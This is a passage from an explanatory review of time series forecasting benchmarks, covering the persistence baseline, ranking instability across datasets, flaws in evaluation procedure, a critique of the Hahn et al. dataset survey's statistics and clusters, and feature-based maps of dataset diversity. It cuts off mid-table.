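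Economic data, such as the price of the same basket of goods in different countries, can sometimes improve on persistence, the forecast that repeats the last observed value. But the dataset contains no such data, so a model that departs from persistence is mostly fitting noise. When Zeng and colleagues tested persistence on the exchange rates, it beat every transformer by around 45%. NLinear has an advantage here because its forecast is exactly persistence when all its weights are zero.

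The blog post lists recent papers that tested on the exchange rates without reporting persistence (repeating the last observed value) as a baseline. They include Autoformer and iTransformer, a popular transformer that applies attention across variables. Readers of these papers can see which model had the lowest error, but not whether any model beat persistence. The rankings may therefore only show which model lost to persistence by the smallest margin.

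### How to find a champion

Researchers' choice of test datasets can also determine which model ranks first. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Roque and colleagues (2025) could make 46% of the models they compared look like the best available by choosing just four test datasets. The rankings of deep learning models were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than those of classical methods.

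This can happen without dishonesty. There are 1,001 ways to choose four datasets out of 14, and many are easy to justify. For example, a researcher might leave out the influenza data because it is so small, or average the four ETT datasets because they are so similar, as iTransformer did.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, ran the same test on five leading models: DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeXer (a transformer that applies attention across both variables and segments of time) and TimeMixer (a network without attention that combines coarse and fine versions of a series). The 14 datasets included seven of the usual nine and others such as air quality, pedestrian counts and rainfall. For each model, they automatically searched settings such as learning rate, model size and a look-back window of 96 to 512 steps, with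 a limit of 40 trials. They then trained the best configuration three times from different random starting points. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

| Model | Comparisons won in its own paper (MSE) | Average rank of five in the new test (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 93.8%, or 81.2% with tuning of all models | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33.3%, or 71.4% after averaging | 2.93 |
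| TimeXer | 85.7% | 2.93 |

Five models that finished in random order would each have an average rank of about 3. That is almost exactly what happened.

By average error, however, iTransformer looked clearly the best, at 0.57 against 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. But nearly all of its lead came from one dataset, MotorImagery. Without that dataset, the four models scored between 0.48 and 0.51. TimeMixer is missing from this comparison because it failed to converge properly on the exchange rates, and its average error over all 14 datasets was 2,408.

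Dropping one forecast horizon could also change which model ranked first. On six common datasets, TimeXer had the lowest average error if Brigato and colleagues left out the 96-step or the 192-step horizon, DLinear if they left out 336 steps, and iTransformer if they left out 720.

Brigato and colleagues also showed how easily they could have claimed a new best model. They combined iTransformer and PatchTST into a model called iPatch, which got the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and the second-best average error. Many papers would have stopped there, but they ran a Friedman test, which asks whether differences in rank across datasets are larger than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.95, so they had no evidence that any of the six models differed. They did find that iPatch was better than iTransformer, with a lower error on 11 of the 14 datasets, and they recommend making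 narrow claims of this kind.

A test on 14 datasets can miss real but modest differences, so this result does not prove that the models are equally good. It does make the large winning percentages in the original papers hard to believe. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) extended the study to eight models on 14 datasets and about 5,000 trained networks in the journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They again concluded that slight changes to the experiments or metrics could overturn the belief that each new model advances the field. The study covers supervised models, which researchers train on the data in question, not foundation models.

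### Faults in the procedure

Hewamalage and colleagues (2023) and Christoph Bergmeir (2024), who helped build the Monash archive, have criticised forecasting evaluation more broadly. Qiao and colleagues cite both when they say that some of the datasets, such as the exchange rates, may not be forecastable, and that researchers often test models in ways that have little to do with how anyone uses forecasts. On testing, they point to Bergmeir's work on the habit of using the same horizons for every dataset. As the table of datasets shows, 720 steps means five days for the weather and almost two years for exchange rates, and nobody chose either length because a user needed it.

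Electricity price forecasting is another example, though it is outside the usual nine datasets. According to the blog post on broken benchmarks, most European power is sold at an auction around noon for delivery the next day, so traders need one forecast a day, made about 12 hours before the period it covers. Some papers instead make a new forecast every hour for the next 24 hours, which is easier but no use for the auction.

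Averaging the error over the whole horizon also hides where the errors occur. A model that is moderately accurate for all 100 steps can have the same score as one that is excellent for the first few steps and useless after that, but only the moderately accurate model helps someone who needs a forecast for step 100.

The long-horizon protocol is better in one respect than much of what came later, because long-horizon papers roll the window through the test data, while many studies of foundation models use only one cutoff per series. Meyer and colleagues say that testing on rolling windows is widely regarded as best practice, and they credit Hewamalage and colleagues with the point that it can be done without retraining the model each time.

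Other faults are hidden in the code. To save time, programs process test windows in batches, and some discard the last batch if it is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues tested this "drop last" trick on ETTh2 with a horizon of 336 steps. The test set has 2,545 windows, so a batch size of 512 discards 497 of them, about a fifth.

| Model | Error with nothing discarded (batch size 1) | Batch size 64 | Batch size 512 | Fall from first to last |
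|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 17% |
| DLinear | 0.487 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 13% |
| FEDformer | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.374 | 9% |

The errors fell by 9% to 17% although the models did not change. FEDformer beat PatchTST when the program kept every window, but PatchTST beat FEDformer at batch sizes of 64 and above. By comparison, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, give an example of a typical results table in which three recent methods have errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on ETTm1. They ask what has really improved when a model's MSE falls by 0.003.

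Results also depend on the look-back window. Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, criticises the habit of comparing models at a single window, usually 96 steps. A shared window can be unfair to models that need a longer one. Zeng and colleagues had warned that their linear models do, but Brigato and colleagues point out that later papers still tested one of them, DLinear, at 96 steps. Tuning DLinear, including its window, cut its error on the weather data by about 15% at the shortest horizon.

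Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, looked at another choice that papers often don't mention. Some models share all their parameters between the variables of a dataset, while others also learn a few parameters for each variable, so they can treat customer 12 differently from customer 200. Moretti and colleagues sometimes had to read the code to find out which kind a model was. They added or removed these per-variable parameters in four models and compared the errors at a horizon of 96. On the electricity data, TimeMixer's error was 0.151 with them and 0.180 without. Adding them to a plain transformer reduced its error from 0.151 to 0.136, lower than that of any of the more elaborate models in the comparison. On the traffic data, they made most of the models worse. A researcher who compares a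 model that has these parameters with one that doesn't may credit the architecture for a difference that comes from the parameters.

Comparisons often left out classical methods. Qiu and colleagues tested vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from the past values of all of them, against four recent models and linear regression. VAR had the lowest error on a stock market dataset but did worse than PatchTST on an influenza dataset, where linear regression failed completely. Neither old nor new methods are reliably best, but a paper still has to include classical methods to show that a new model is worth using.

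The focus on long-horizon forecasting also favoured certain kinds of model. *ProbTS*, by Zhang, Wen and colleagues, measured how far the values within each forecast window depart from a bell curve. The departure was larger for short-horizon tasks (0.28 to 0.50), some of them on the same data, than for long-horizon tasks (0.07 to 0.17). Networks designed for the long-horizon datasets tended to lose their advantage on the short-horizon tasks.

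### Why researchers kept using it

There is a reasonable case for the collection. Qiao and colleagues attribute its spread to its moderate scale and ease of use. The files are public and fit on an ordinary computer, so a student with one graphics card can test a new idea quickly. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want the field to stop treating the collection as a contest, but they accept that its standard format made results easier to compare and reproduce. Even the blog post on broken benchmarks says that shared tasks let researchers try ideas quickly without worrying about applications.

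The shared collection also made the problem easier to expose. Because everyone had used the same data and horizons, Zeng and colleagues could compare their linear results with the transformer scores published in the FEDformer paper. This would have been much harder if each team had still been choosing its own four to six datasets. But the scores were less comparable than they looked, since results under the same table headings often came from different look-back windows, tuning and discarded batches.

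The collection clearly passes only one of the four tests of a general benchmark, wide use. It is also impossible to say how much forecasts on it can still improve. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster can never reach zero error, and that the field has no general lower bound to aim for. If scores on the electricity data stop falling, researchers may have reached the limit of what is predictable, or they may just not have found a better method.

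Papers were still using the collection in 2026, even though newer and broader benchmarks were available. *To See Far, Look Close* (January 2026) reports scores at the usual four horizons. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto wrote in March that this style of results table still dominated at major conferences, including NeurIPS, KDD and AAAI. Moretti and colleagues argue against current benchmarking in a paper for ICML 2026, but their own experiments use the electricity, weather and traffic data, plus a solar power dataset.

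*Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (November 2026) still tests on all nine datasets with a look-back window of 96 steps (36 for influenza), but its comparisons are more careful than those in earlier papers. The team reran every model in one program instead of copying scores from other papers, and listed where the settings for each run came from. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found no published settings for the look-back window they used, so they adapted the nearest ones.

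## What did a survey of public forecasting datasets find, and how did it group them?

Many people who applied deep learning to forecasting worked outside machine learning, often with data from their own field. *Time Series Dataset Survey for Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Hahn, Langer and colleagues, 2023) lists public datasets used in this research, counts how often papers used each one, and sorts 20 of them into groups with similar statistics.

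Earlier surveys had mostly compared models. Of the 16 that Hahn and colleagues checked, three used data from more than one domain, only one gave easy access to its datasets, and none analysed the datasets.

### 293 papers and 53 datasets

Hahn and colleagues first searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers on forecasting with deep learning. Requiring at least ten citations cut more than 1,000 papers to 207. They required only five citations for papers from 2021, which had had little time to collect them, and this added 43 papers. Another 43 came from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and datasets. For each forecasting dataset on the site, they took at most ten papers, choosing those whose code had the most stars on GitHub.

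They left out COVID-19 data, which Johns Hopkins University was already collecting in one place, and finance, which they considered a field of its own. Each dataset also had to be a file that anyone could download without signing in, from an English-language website that worked in every country. This left 53 datasets, 39 from the Web of Science papers and 22 from Papers with Code, with eight in both.

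No domain dominated the list. Weather had eight datasets, electricity seven and air quality five. Hahn and colleagues had expected many papers on machine sensors in factories but found fewer than three, probably because companies rarely publish such data.

The files were often awkward to use. About 62% were in CSV format, and 28% of the datasets had no timestamps, so models could not use calendar information such as public holidays. Some papers gave a broken link or no link, and some datasets from different domains had the same name. Size depended heavily on frequency. Datasets recorded every minute averaged about 1.4 million values, while the two yearly ones averaged about 11,000.

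Hahn and colleagues defined a benchmark dataset as one that a high percentage of papers use, that is large enough for deep learning, and that covers several domains. They did not require common rules for testing. The most-used dataset, which contains electricity data, appeared in 16 papers but covered only one domain. M4, the second most used, was the closest to a benchmark because of its size and mix of domains, but it appeared only once among the Web of Science papers. They concluded that no general benchmark existed and attributed this partly to the variety of time series.

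### Did the search miss the long-horizon datasets?

In a published report, one of the journal's referees asked whether Web of Science and Papers with Code covered machine learning conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI, and with what delay. The question matters because the long-horizon collection spread mainly through those conferences.

How often papers used the same datasets seems to depend on where the survey found the papers. Among the 250 papers from Web of Science, only four datasets appeared more than once, and the most popular appeared four times. Among the 43 papers from Papers with Code, at least 15 used the electricity data. So researchers who published their code were already using common datasets, while those who wrote applied papers mostly were not. Combining the two groups makes shared datasets look rarer than they were in machine learning.

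Even the count of 16 is a poor measure of use, because Hahn and colleagues chose the Papers with Code papers by dataset and took at most ten for each. This guaranteed some repetition but also limited how popular any dataset could appear.

The search also came too early to find many papers that reused the tests from Informer and Autoformer, which were still new when Hahn and colleagues extracted the 2021 papers in December of that year. Leaving out finance would have excluded the exchange rates. The survey's running text discusses the electricity data, M4 and M5, but not the transformer temperature data (ETT) or the Monash archive, which had come out in 2021 and covered more domains than M4.

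*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) lists frequently used datasets for energy, traffic, weather, exchange rates and disease outbreaks, the same domains as the long-horizon collection. It still cites Hahn and colleagues for the lack of a general benchmark, which is consistent because researchers can share a set of datasets that is not general. The main conclusion of Hahn and colleagues' survey therefore holds, but its claim that forecasting had no frequently used datasets was already out of date when it appeared in March 2023.

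Another referee pointed out that published papers are a biased sample of forecasting work, because a study in which simple exponential smoothing performs best may not be novel enough to publish. Some datasets that are common in practice will therefore never appear in the literature, so a better search would not find them.

### Testing for stationarity

Hahn and colleagues compared the 20 datasets that had a single clearly defined column to forecast, with values that had not been aggregated over time or places. They calculated three statistical features of each column with tsfresh (2016), a Python library. If a column had more than a million values, they used a continuous stretch of a million.

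One of the three numbers comes from a test of whether the series is *stationary*, meaning that its average, its variance and the relationship between values a given distance apart stay the same over time. A machine's vibration during steady running may be stationary, while a country's population is not. If a model learns the typical level of a non-stationary series, that level may have changed by the time the model has to forecast.

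Hahn and colleagues used the *augmented Dickey-Fuller test*, which fits an equation to the changes in the series:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \gamma y_{t-1} + \delta_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \dots + \delta_k \Delta y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here Δ*y* is the change from one step to the next, *ε* is random noise, and the *δ* terms allow for the influence of recent changes. If *γ* is negative, a high value tends to be followed by a fall and a low value by a rise, so the series keeps returning to its average. If *γ* is zero, nothing pulls the series back and it wanders like a random walk. Such a series has a *unit root*.

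The test's null hypothesis is that *γ* is zero, so a p-value below 0.05 is evidence against a unit root and in favour of stationarity. Hahn and colleagues mistakenly write that such a p-value confirms the null hypothesis. They still label these series stationary, as is usual, so the wording error does not seem to have affected their results.

The survey found that around 90% of the datasets were stationary, but the test it used can classify series as stationary when they do not fit the definition. An hourly electricity demand series, for example, is not strictly stationary, because average demand at 3 a.m. differs from average demand at 6 p.m. The test will usually classify it as stationary anyway, because demand returns to the same range every day.

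The test result also depends on the length of the series. Suppose a series closes 0.1% of the gap to its average at each step, with some noise added. It is stationary, but it needs almost 700 steps to close half of a gap. With 500 values, it looks like a random walk, and the test will usually find no evidence against a unit root. With a million values, the test will find overwhelming evidence against one. Two of the datasets that Hahn and colleagues classified as non-stationary, numbers 10 and 12 in their list, were also the smallest, with fewer than 1,000 values each. They may be non-stationary, or they may be too short for the test to tell.

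One referee objected that non-stationary series are very common in real life and that failing to categorise them hurt the results. Leaving out finance probably made this worse, since exchange rates and share prices are standard examples of series that behave like random walks.

### Autocorrelation and repeated values

The other two numbers measure patterns in the values. For example, a thermometer that takes four readings a day might record 2, 5, 8 and 5 degrees on the first day and 2, 5, 7 and 6 on the second. The second day is almost the same as the first.

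*Autocorrelation* measures how similar a series is to a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, called the *lag*. In tsfresh the autocorrelation at lag *l* is

$$R(l) = \frac{d_1 d_{1+l} + d_2 d_{2+l} + \dots + d_{n-l}\,d_n}{(n-l)\,\sigma^2}$$

Each *d* is a value's difference from the series average, *n* is the number of values and *σ*² is their variance. In the example, the average is 5, *σ*² is 4, and the differences are −3, 0, 3, 0, −3, 0, 2 and 1. Lag 4 compares each reading with the one at the same time the next day. The products of the paired differences are 9, 0, 6 and 0, which add up to 15. Dividing by 4 × 4 gives 0.94.

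| Lag | Sum of products | Divided by | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 × 4 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −24 | 6 × 4 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −3 | 5 × 4 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 × 4 | 0.94 |

The autocorrelation of 0.94 at lag 4 shows the daily pattern clearly. But Hahn and colleagues averaged the autocorrelation over lags up to 40 instead of looking for the lag with the strongest correlation. They treated a high average as a sign of regular, repeating patterns. In the example, the average over the four lags is −0.04, which would suggest no pattern. Regular cycles generally have this problem, because values half a cycle apart are negatively correlated and cancel out the positive correlations in the average.

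For the same reason, the average depends on the time between readings. For a perfectly smooth daily cycle, the average over 40 lags is about −0.10 with hourly readings, 0.55 with readings every ten minutes, and 0.99 with readings every minute. The 40 lags cover 40 hours in the hourly data but only 40 minutes in the minute-by-minute data, and the temperature changes little in 40 minutes. The statistic mainly measures how slowly a series changes from one reading to the next, so a series that drifts slowly without any cycle will also score highly.

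The last number is the *percentage of reoccurring values*, the share of values that appear more than once. The tsfresh library calculates this in two ways. One divides the number of different values that repeat by the total number of different values. The example has five different temperatures (2, 5, 6, 7 and 8), and 2 and 5 repeat, so this gives 2 / 5 = 40%. The other counts readings. Five of the eight readings are a 2 or a 5, which gives 62.5%. The survey's description fits the second version, but the name it uses is closer to the first.

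Repeated values can be informative, for example in sales data with many days of zero sales. But the percentage of repeated values also depends on rounding. A year of hourly temperatures will consist almost entirely of repeats if recorded in whole degrees, but will have hardly any if recorded to five decimal places. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the percentage also tends to rise with the length of the series.

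### A distance based on shared shapes

Hahn and colleagues also wanted to compare the datasets directly, so they chose MPdist, a measure introduced for this kind of comparison in *An Ultra-Fast Time Series Distance Measure to allow Data Mining* (Gharghabi, Imani and colleagues, 2018). MPdist treats two series as similar if they contain many similar short pieces, in any order. Two households' electricity records could be close even if one household uses most power in the morning and the other in the evening, as long as the peaks have similar shapes.

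MPdist takes every possible window of a chosen length from both series and finds the distance from each window to the most similar one in the other series. It then sorts these distances and takes the kth smallest, where k is 5% of the combined length of the two series. Using the largest distance would make the result depend on one faulty reading, while using the smallest would make almost all series look alike.

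By the survey's distance measure, three datasets with frequent short peaks were close to most of the others, because similar peaks appeared in many datasets. Dataset 18, which combined data from several domains, was far from most of the others.

Hahn and colleagues write that MPdist gives different results depending on the direction of the comparison, but Gharghabi and colleagues designed it to be symmetric by including the matches in both directions. The survey probably got different results because it used a different window length for each dataset, and so measured each pair twice with different windows.

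Length is the more serious problem. Gharghabi and colleagues warn that it rarely makes sense to compare series of very different lengths, and the survey's datasets ranged from under 1,000 values to over a million. If one series has 1,000 values and the other a million, MPdist takes roughly the 50,000th smallest distance on the list, but at most about 1,000 of the distances can come from the short series. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which parts of the long series resemble the short one. Hahn and colleagues themselves advised caution about dataset 10, because using long windows on such a small dataset could bias the results.

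### Three clusters and five categories

Hahn and colleagues weighted these four measurements equally and grouped the datasets using *DBSCAN*, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius starts a cluster, the cluster grows through any neighbours that also have enough neighbours, and points that no cluster reaches are outliers. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, but the radius and the minimum strongly affect the result. Hahn and colleagues chose both by trying values and inspecting the results.

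| Group | Datasets | Average autocorrelation | Repeated values | Average number of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 8 | Below 0.56 | Above 76% | 528,922 |
| Cluster 2 | 4 | Above 0.59 | Above 88% | 1,705,981 |
| Cluster 3 | 3 | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | 32,850 |
| Outliers | 5 | Varied | Varied | Not comparable |

Cluster 1 contained three of the four air quality datasets, which suggests that the method detected some real similarity within that domain. Cluster 2 contained two electricity datasets, and the datasets in cluster 3 all came from different domains.

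The clusters also differ greatly in the number of values per dataset. Autocorrelation and the share of repeats are both highest in the cluster with the most values and lowest in the one with the fewest. The clusters may therefore partly reflect how often and for how long people recorded the data, since frequent recording raises the average autocorrelation and long records raise the share of repeats. The clusters contain only 15 datasets, too few to separate this effect from real differences between the series.

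Hahn and colleagues then turned the clusters into categories that other researchers could use. They counted the share of repeated values as high when it was above 75% and low when it was below 25%, and the average autocorrelation as high when it was above 0.59.

| Category | Stationary? | Repeated values | Autocorrelation | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | High | Low to medium | Cluster 1 |
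| 2 | Yes | High | High | Cluster 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Low | Low | Cluster 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Low | High | Dataset 18 only |
| 5 | No | Any | Any | A few outliers |

Hahn and colleagues classify dataset 18 inconsistently. They list datasets 10, 12 and 18 as non-stationary in their test results, but dataset 18 is also their only example of category 4, which is for stationary series. Dataset 18 more likely passed the test and was listed as non-stationary by mistake, because they report that 90% of the 20 datasets are stationary, which leaves two that are not, and they write that "both" non-stationary datasets were among the outliers. If dataset 18 did fail the test, category 4 has no examples.

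The thresholds are fragile too. One referee asked whether they came from experiments or were arbitrary, and in the published version they follow the edges of clusters of three to eight datasets. The autocorrelation limit of 0.59 is in the narrow gap between clusters 1 and 2, which a few more datasets could easily fill. The categories also leave out stationary series with a medium share of repeated values, such as dataset 19, whose share lay between the two main groups.

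### Using a public dataset as a stand-in

Hahn and colleagues intended the categories to help researchers whose data are private. For example, a manufacturer might want to forecast the pressure in its pumps but be unable to publish the readings. It could calculate the three statistics for its data, find that the series belongs in category 2, and choose a public dataset from cluster 2, perhaps one of the two on electricity. It could then publish its model's results on both the pump data and the public dataset. Outsiders could not check the pump results, but they could reproduce the electricity results and compare other models with them.

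This is a sensible aim, because many application papers use data that nobody else can get. It would also be easy, since the statistics take little computing and don't reveal the readings. But a stand-in is useful only if a model that does well on it also tends to do well on the private data, and the survey included no forecasting experiments to test this. One referee made a related point about MPdist, that there was no ground truth for how similar the datasets were. A direct check would be to rank several models on every dataset and see whether the rankings agree more within clusters than between them. The evidence would still be weak, because the clusters contain only three, four and eight datasets.

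Some matches may also be poor. A daily cycle with readings every minute and a slow drift without a cycle can both have a high average autocorrelation, but a seasonal naive forecast would do well only on the first. MPdist may not prevent such matches, because it can ignore the parts of two series that differ. Gharghabi and colleagues intended this, and give the example of handwritten names turned into series. "Lisabeth" is close to both "Lisa" and "Beth", though "Lisa" and "Beth" have almost nothing in common. Two datasets could therefore end up in the same cluster through their resemblance to a third, which is a disadvantage if one is meant to stand in for the other.

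Another problem is that the survey described each dataset by one column, although most forecasting datasets contain many series. For example, a file might list 1,000 days of sales for a corner shop selling about ten items a day, followed by 1,000 days for a supermarket selling about 1,000. Even if sales in both shops varied at random from day to day, the average autocorrelation of the combined column would be close to 1, because almost every value has neighbours from the same shop. That figure would reflect the difference between the shops and wouldn't help forecast sales in either. Dataset 18, which covers several domains, is the clearest case of a dataset that needs more than one set of statistics. The single column also leaves out any covariates, which often matter more for choosing a model than the share of repeated values.

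The survey was the cover story of *Forecasting*'s Volume 5, Issue 1 (2023), but the journal's page showed only 12 citations in February 2026. Like the survey, *ARIES* (2025), a method for recommending forecasting models, uses the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, but it combines it with tests of other properties.

### A benchmark that covers every category

Hahn and colleagues also recommended building a general benchmark from datasets that together cover a combination of the categories. They noted that public data lacked non-stationary series and series with weak patterns. One referee had complained about the same shortage, because strong seasonal patterns make forecasting easier and a test full of them less interesting.

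The referee who doubted the need for one benchmark dataset thought thousands of different datasets would be more appropriate because time series vary so much. The published survey comes fairly close to this view, since it calls for a "conglomerate" of datasets. The main difference is over whether someone should choose the datasets according to a plan.

A plan is useful even if these categories are crude, because without one a benchmark tends to contain whatever is easy to download. The survey shows that this means a lot of weather, electricity and air quality data. But five datasets, one from each category, would satisfy the recommendation even if they were all hourly measurements from a single city. The categories don't require different frequencies, horizons or covariates, or even different domains.

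## Can statistical features show whether a collection of series is general?

Hahn and colleagues described each dataset by a single column, while other researchers calculate features for every series. They plot each series as a point, with its features as coordinates, and look at how widely the points spread. A collection whose points all lie close together is narrow, whatever domains its series come from, and one whose points are far apart is varied, at least in the properties that the features measure.

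### Trend, seasonality and entropy

Most of these studies first split each series with *STL*, short for seasonal and trend decomposition using Loess. Loess is a smoothing method that fits short curves to neighbouring points. The decomposition writes each value as the sum of a slowly changing trend *T*, a repeating seasonal pattern *S* and a remainder *R*. Two features then compare the variance of the remainder with the variance of the remainder plus one of the other parts:

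$$\text{Trend strength}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T+R)}\right)$$

$$\text{Seasonal strength}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

Both are close to 0 when the remainder swamps the pattern and close to 1 when there is almost no remainder. Suppose a series has four readings a day, and the decomposition of two days gives these (invented) parts:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
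|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Seasonal pattern | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Remainder | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Series | 7 | 10 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 18 |

The variance is 1 for the remainder, 6.25 for the trend plus the remainder, and 9 for the seasonal pattern plus the remainder. The trend strength is therefore 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84, and the seasonal strength is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. If the remainder were three times as large at every step, these would fall to 0.37 and 0.47, even with the same trend and daily pattern.

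The R package *tsfeatures* gives a trend strength of 0.99 and a seasonal strength of 0.94 for a well-known series of monthly airline passenger totals. Yearly sunspot numbers have a trend strength of 0.125. Their seasonal strength is 0 by definition because the package treats yearly data as non-seasonal, even though sunspot numbers rise and fall over a cycle of about 11 years.

*Spectral entropy* is a rough measure of how hard a series is to forecast. Any series can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves. The entropy is low when a few waves account for nearly all the variance, as in a regular daily cycle, and close to its maximum of 1 when all the waves contribute about equally, as in random noise. The airline series has an entropy of 0.30.

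A series with low entropy can still be hard to forecast. In a random walk, slow waves account for most of the variance, so the entropy is low. The trend strength is usually high too, because the smoothed trend follows the series as it wanders. Exchange rates can therefore look orderly and trending on these two features, even though the best forecast may be to repeat the last value.

### From features to a map

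Hyndman, Kang and Smith-Miles (2016) applied these features to the M3 competition data in *Exploring time series collections used for forecast evaluation*. Every M3 series was positive, had between 14 and 126 values, and came from business, demography, finance or economics. They wondered whether the competition had favoured methods that suit such data, and how to tell whether a collection covers the range of possible patterns.

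They described each series by six features: trend strength, seasonal strength, spectral entropy, the number of steps in a season, the autocorrelation at lag 1, and the parameter of the *Box-Cox transformation*, which evens out fluctuations that grow as a series grows. Trend strength had a correlation of 0.85 with the autocorrelation and −0.76 with spectral entropy, so three of the six features largely measured the same thing.

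Six coordinates are too many to plot, so researchers usually reduce them to two with *principal component analysis* (PCA). It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Researchers then plot each point by its position along these two directions. Kang, Hyndman and Smith-Miles (2017), in *Visualising forecasting algorithm performance using time series instance spaces*, called the resulting plane an *instance space*. They used it to show where different forecasting methods did well, and found the M3 series less diverse than they would have liked. They also proposed a way to generate artificial series with chosen features to fill the gaps.

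Some regions of the plane are empty because no series could fall there, so they aren't gaps in a collection's coverage. For example, a series with a very strong trend can't also have nearly maximal entropy. Generating series helps identify these regions, because if nobody can fill a region artificially, real series probably can't fill it either.

### Do competition series resemble real ones?

A collection can cover more of the plane than M3 does and still not resemble the series that people actually forecast. In *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020) compared the features of older competition and benchmark data with those of M4, which they treated as a stand-in for the real world. Many popular older collections did not match M4 well. But M4 also has large gaps, so a poor match with it does not show that the older collections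 are unlike real data.

*Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a more concrete standard, comparing the statistical features of Walmart's M5 series with those of sales at Corporación Favorita, the Ecuadorian grocer from the Kaggle contest, and at a Greek supermarket chain. It found only small differences. Findings from M5 are therefore more likely to apply to other grocers, although the features describe only sales, not the prices or promotions behind them.

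Godahewa and colleagues used features to look for gaps in the Monash archive when they built it. They calculated 42 features with *tsfeatures* and 22 more with another package, then used PCA to map the series by five of them: trend strength, seasonal strength, spectral entropy, lag-1 autocorrelation and the Box-Cox parameter. M4's 48,000 monthly series would have dominated the principal components if every series had been included, so they computed the components from at most 300 series per dataset and then placed all the series on the map. They left out four energy datasets because the files were too big to process.

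The M competition series clustered on the side of the map with strong trends and high autocorrelation. Wikipedia page views, car parts sales and hospital data lay towards the other side, where entropy is high. Yearly series from M3, M4 and tourism looked very similar despite coming from different domains, as did hourly electricity use and road traffic. The three daily datasets (cash withdrawals, M4 and page views) differed considerably from one another. So a list of the domains or frequencies in a collection is a poor guide to how varied it is.

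Godahewa and colleagues also concluded from the map that hourly datasets have low seasonal strength. This is surprising for electricity use, which has an obvious daily cycle. Checking this conclusion against the seasonal strengths themselves would be safer, because the map reduces five features to two dimensions.

### Features in TFB and GIFT-Eval

Qiu and colleagues used features to check how varied the data in their TFB benchmark were. They selected 8,068 univariate series from 16 public datasets, keeping the fewest from each that still accounted for 90% of the variance. They then mapped these and eight other collections by five features: trend strength, seasonal strength, stationarity, *shifting* (how much the distribution of values changes over time) and *transition* (how regularly a series moves between low, middle and high values).

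TFB and M4 filled the most cells on this map, though TFB has only about 8% as many series as M4, which suggests a lot of repetition in M4. But a cell counts as full whether it holds one series or a thousand. Because Qiu and colleagues chose the series in TFB for variety, it will also contain more unusual series than a forecaster would normally meet, and a model's average score on it may not match its average performance in practice.

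TFB also offers some evidence on which methods suit which series. Linear models did well on data with rising trends or large shifts, while transformers did better on data with marked seasonality. Qiao and colleagues point out that TFB used a single representative dataset for each characteristic, so other features of those datasets could explain the results.

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, calculated six features: trend strength, seasonal strength, entropy, and three others.

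- The *Hurst exponent* measures how long the influence of past values lasts.
- *Stability* is the variance of the averages of successive blocks of the series. Confusingly, a low value means a more stable series.
- *Lumpiness* is the variance of the variances of those blocks.

They report the average of each feature by domain, frequency, horizon and number of variables. Economic and financial series had the strongest trends, for example, and transport series had the highest entropy. Series with short horizons had stronger trends than those with long ones. These averages show that the groups differ, but not how much the series within each group vary. If half the series in a domain have a trend strength of 1 and half have 0, the average is the same as if every series had 0.5.

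### Scoring models by pattern

Most of this work uses features to describe data. In TIME, Qiao and colleagues also use them to group results, so readers can see how well a model forecasts strongly seasonal series from any domain. They calculate seven features for each of 6,625 variables and turn them into a seven-digit code. For six of the features, the digit is 1 if the value is above the median of the whole collection and 0 otherwise. For stationarity, it is 1 if the series passes the augmented Dickey-Fuller test. The table shows how to calculate the code for an hourly electricity series, using invented values and medians.

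| Feature | What it measures | Series | Median | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend strength | Size of the trend relative to the remainder | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trend linearity | Steepness and direction of the trend | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Seasonal strength | Size of the seasonal pattern relative to the remainder | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Seasonal correlation | Similarity between one cycle and another | 0.88 | 0.60 | 1 |
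| Residual autocorrelation | Similarity between the remainder at one step and the next | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Complexity | Spectral entropy | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Stationarity | Result of the augmented Dickey-Fuller test | p = 0.01 | None | 1 |

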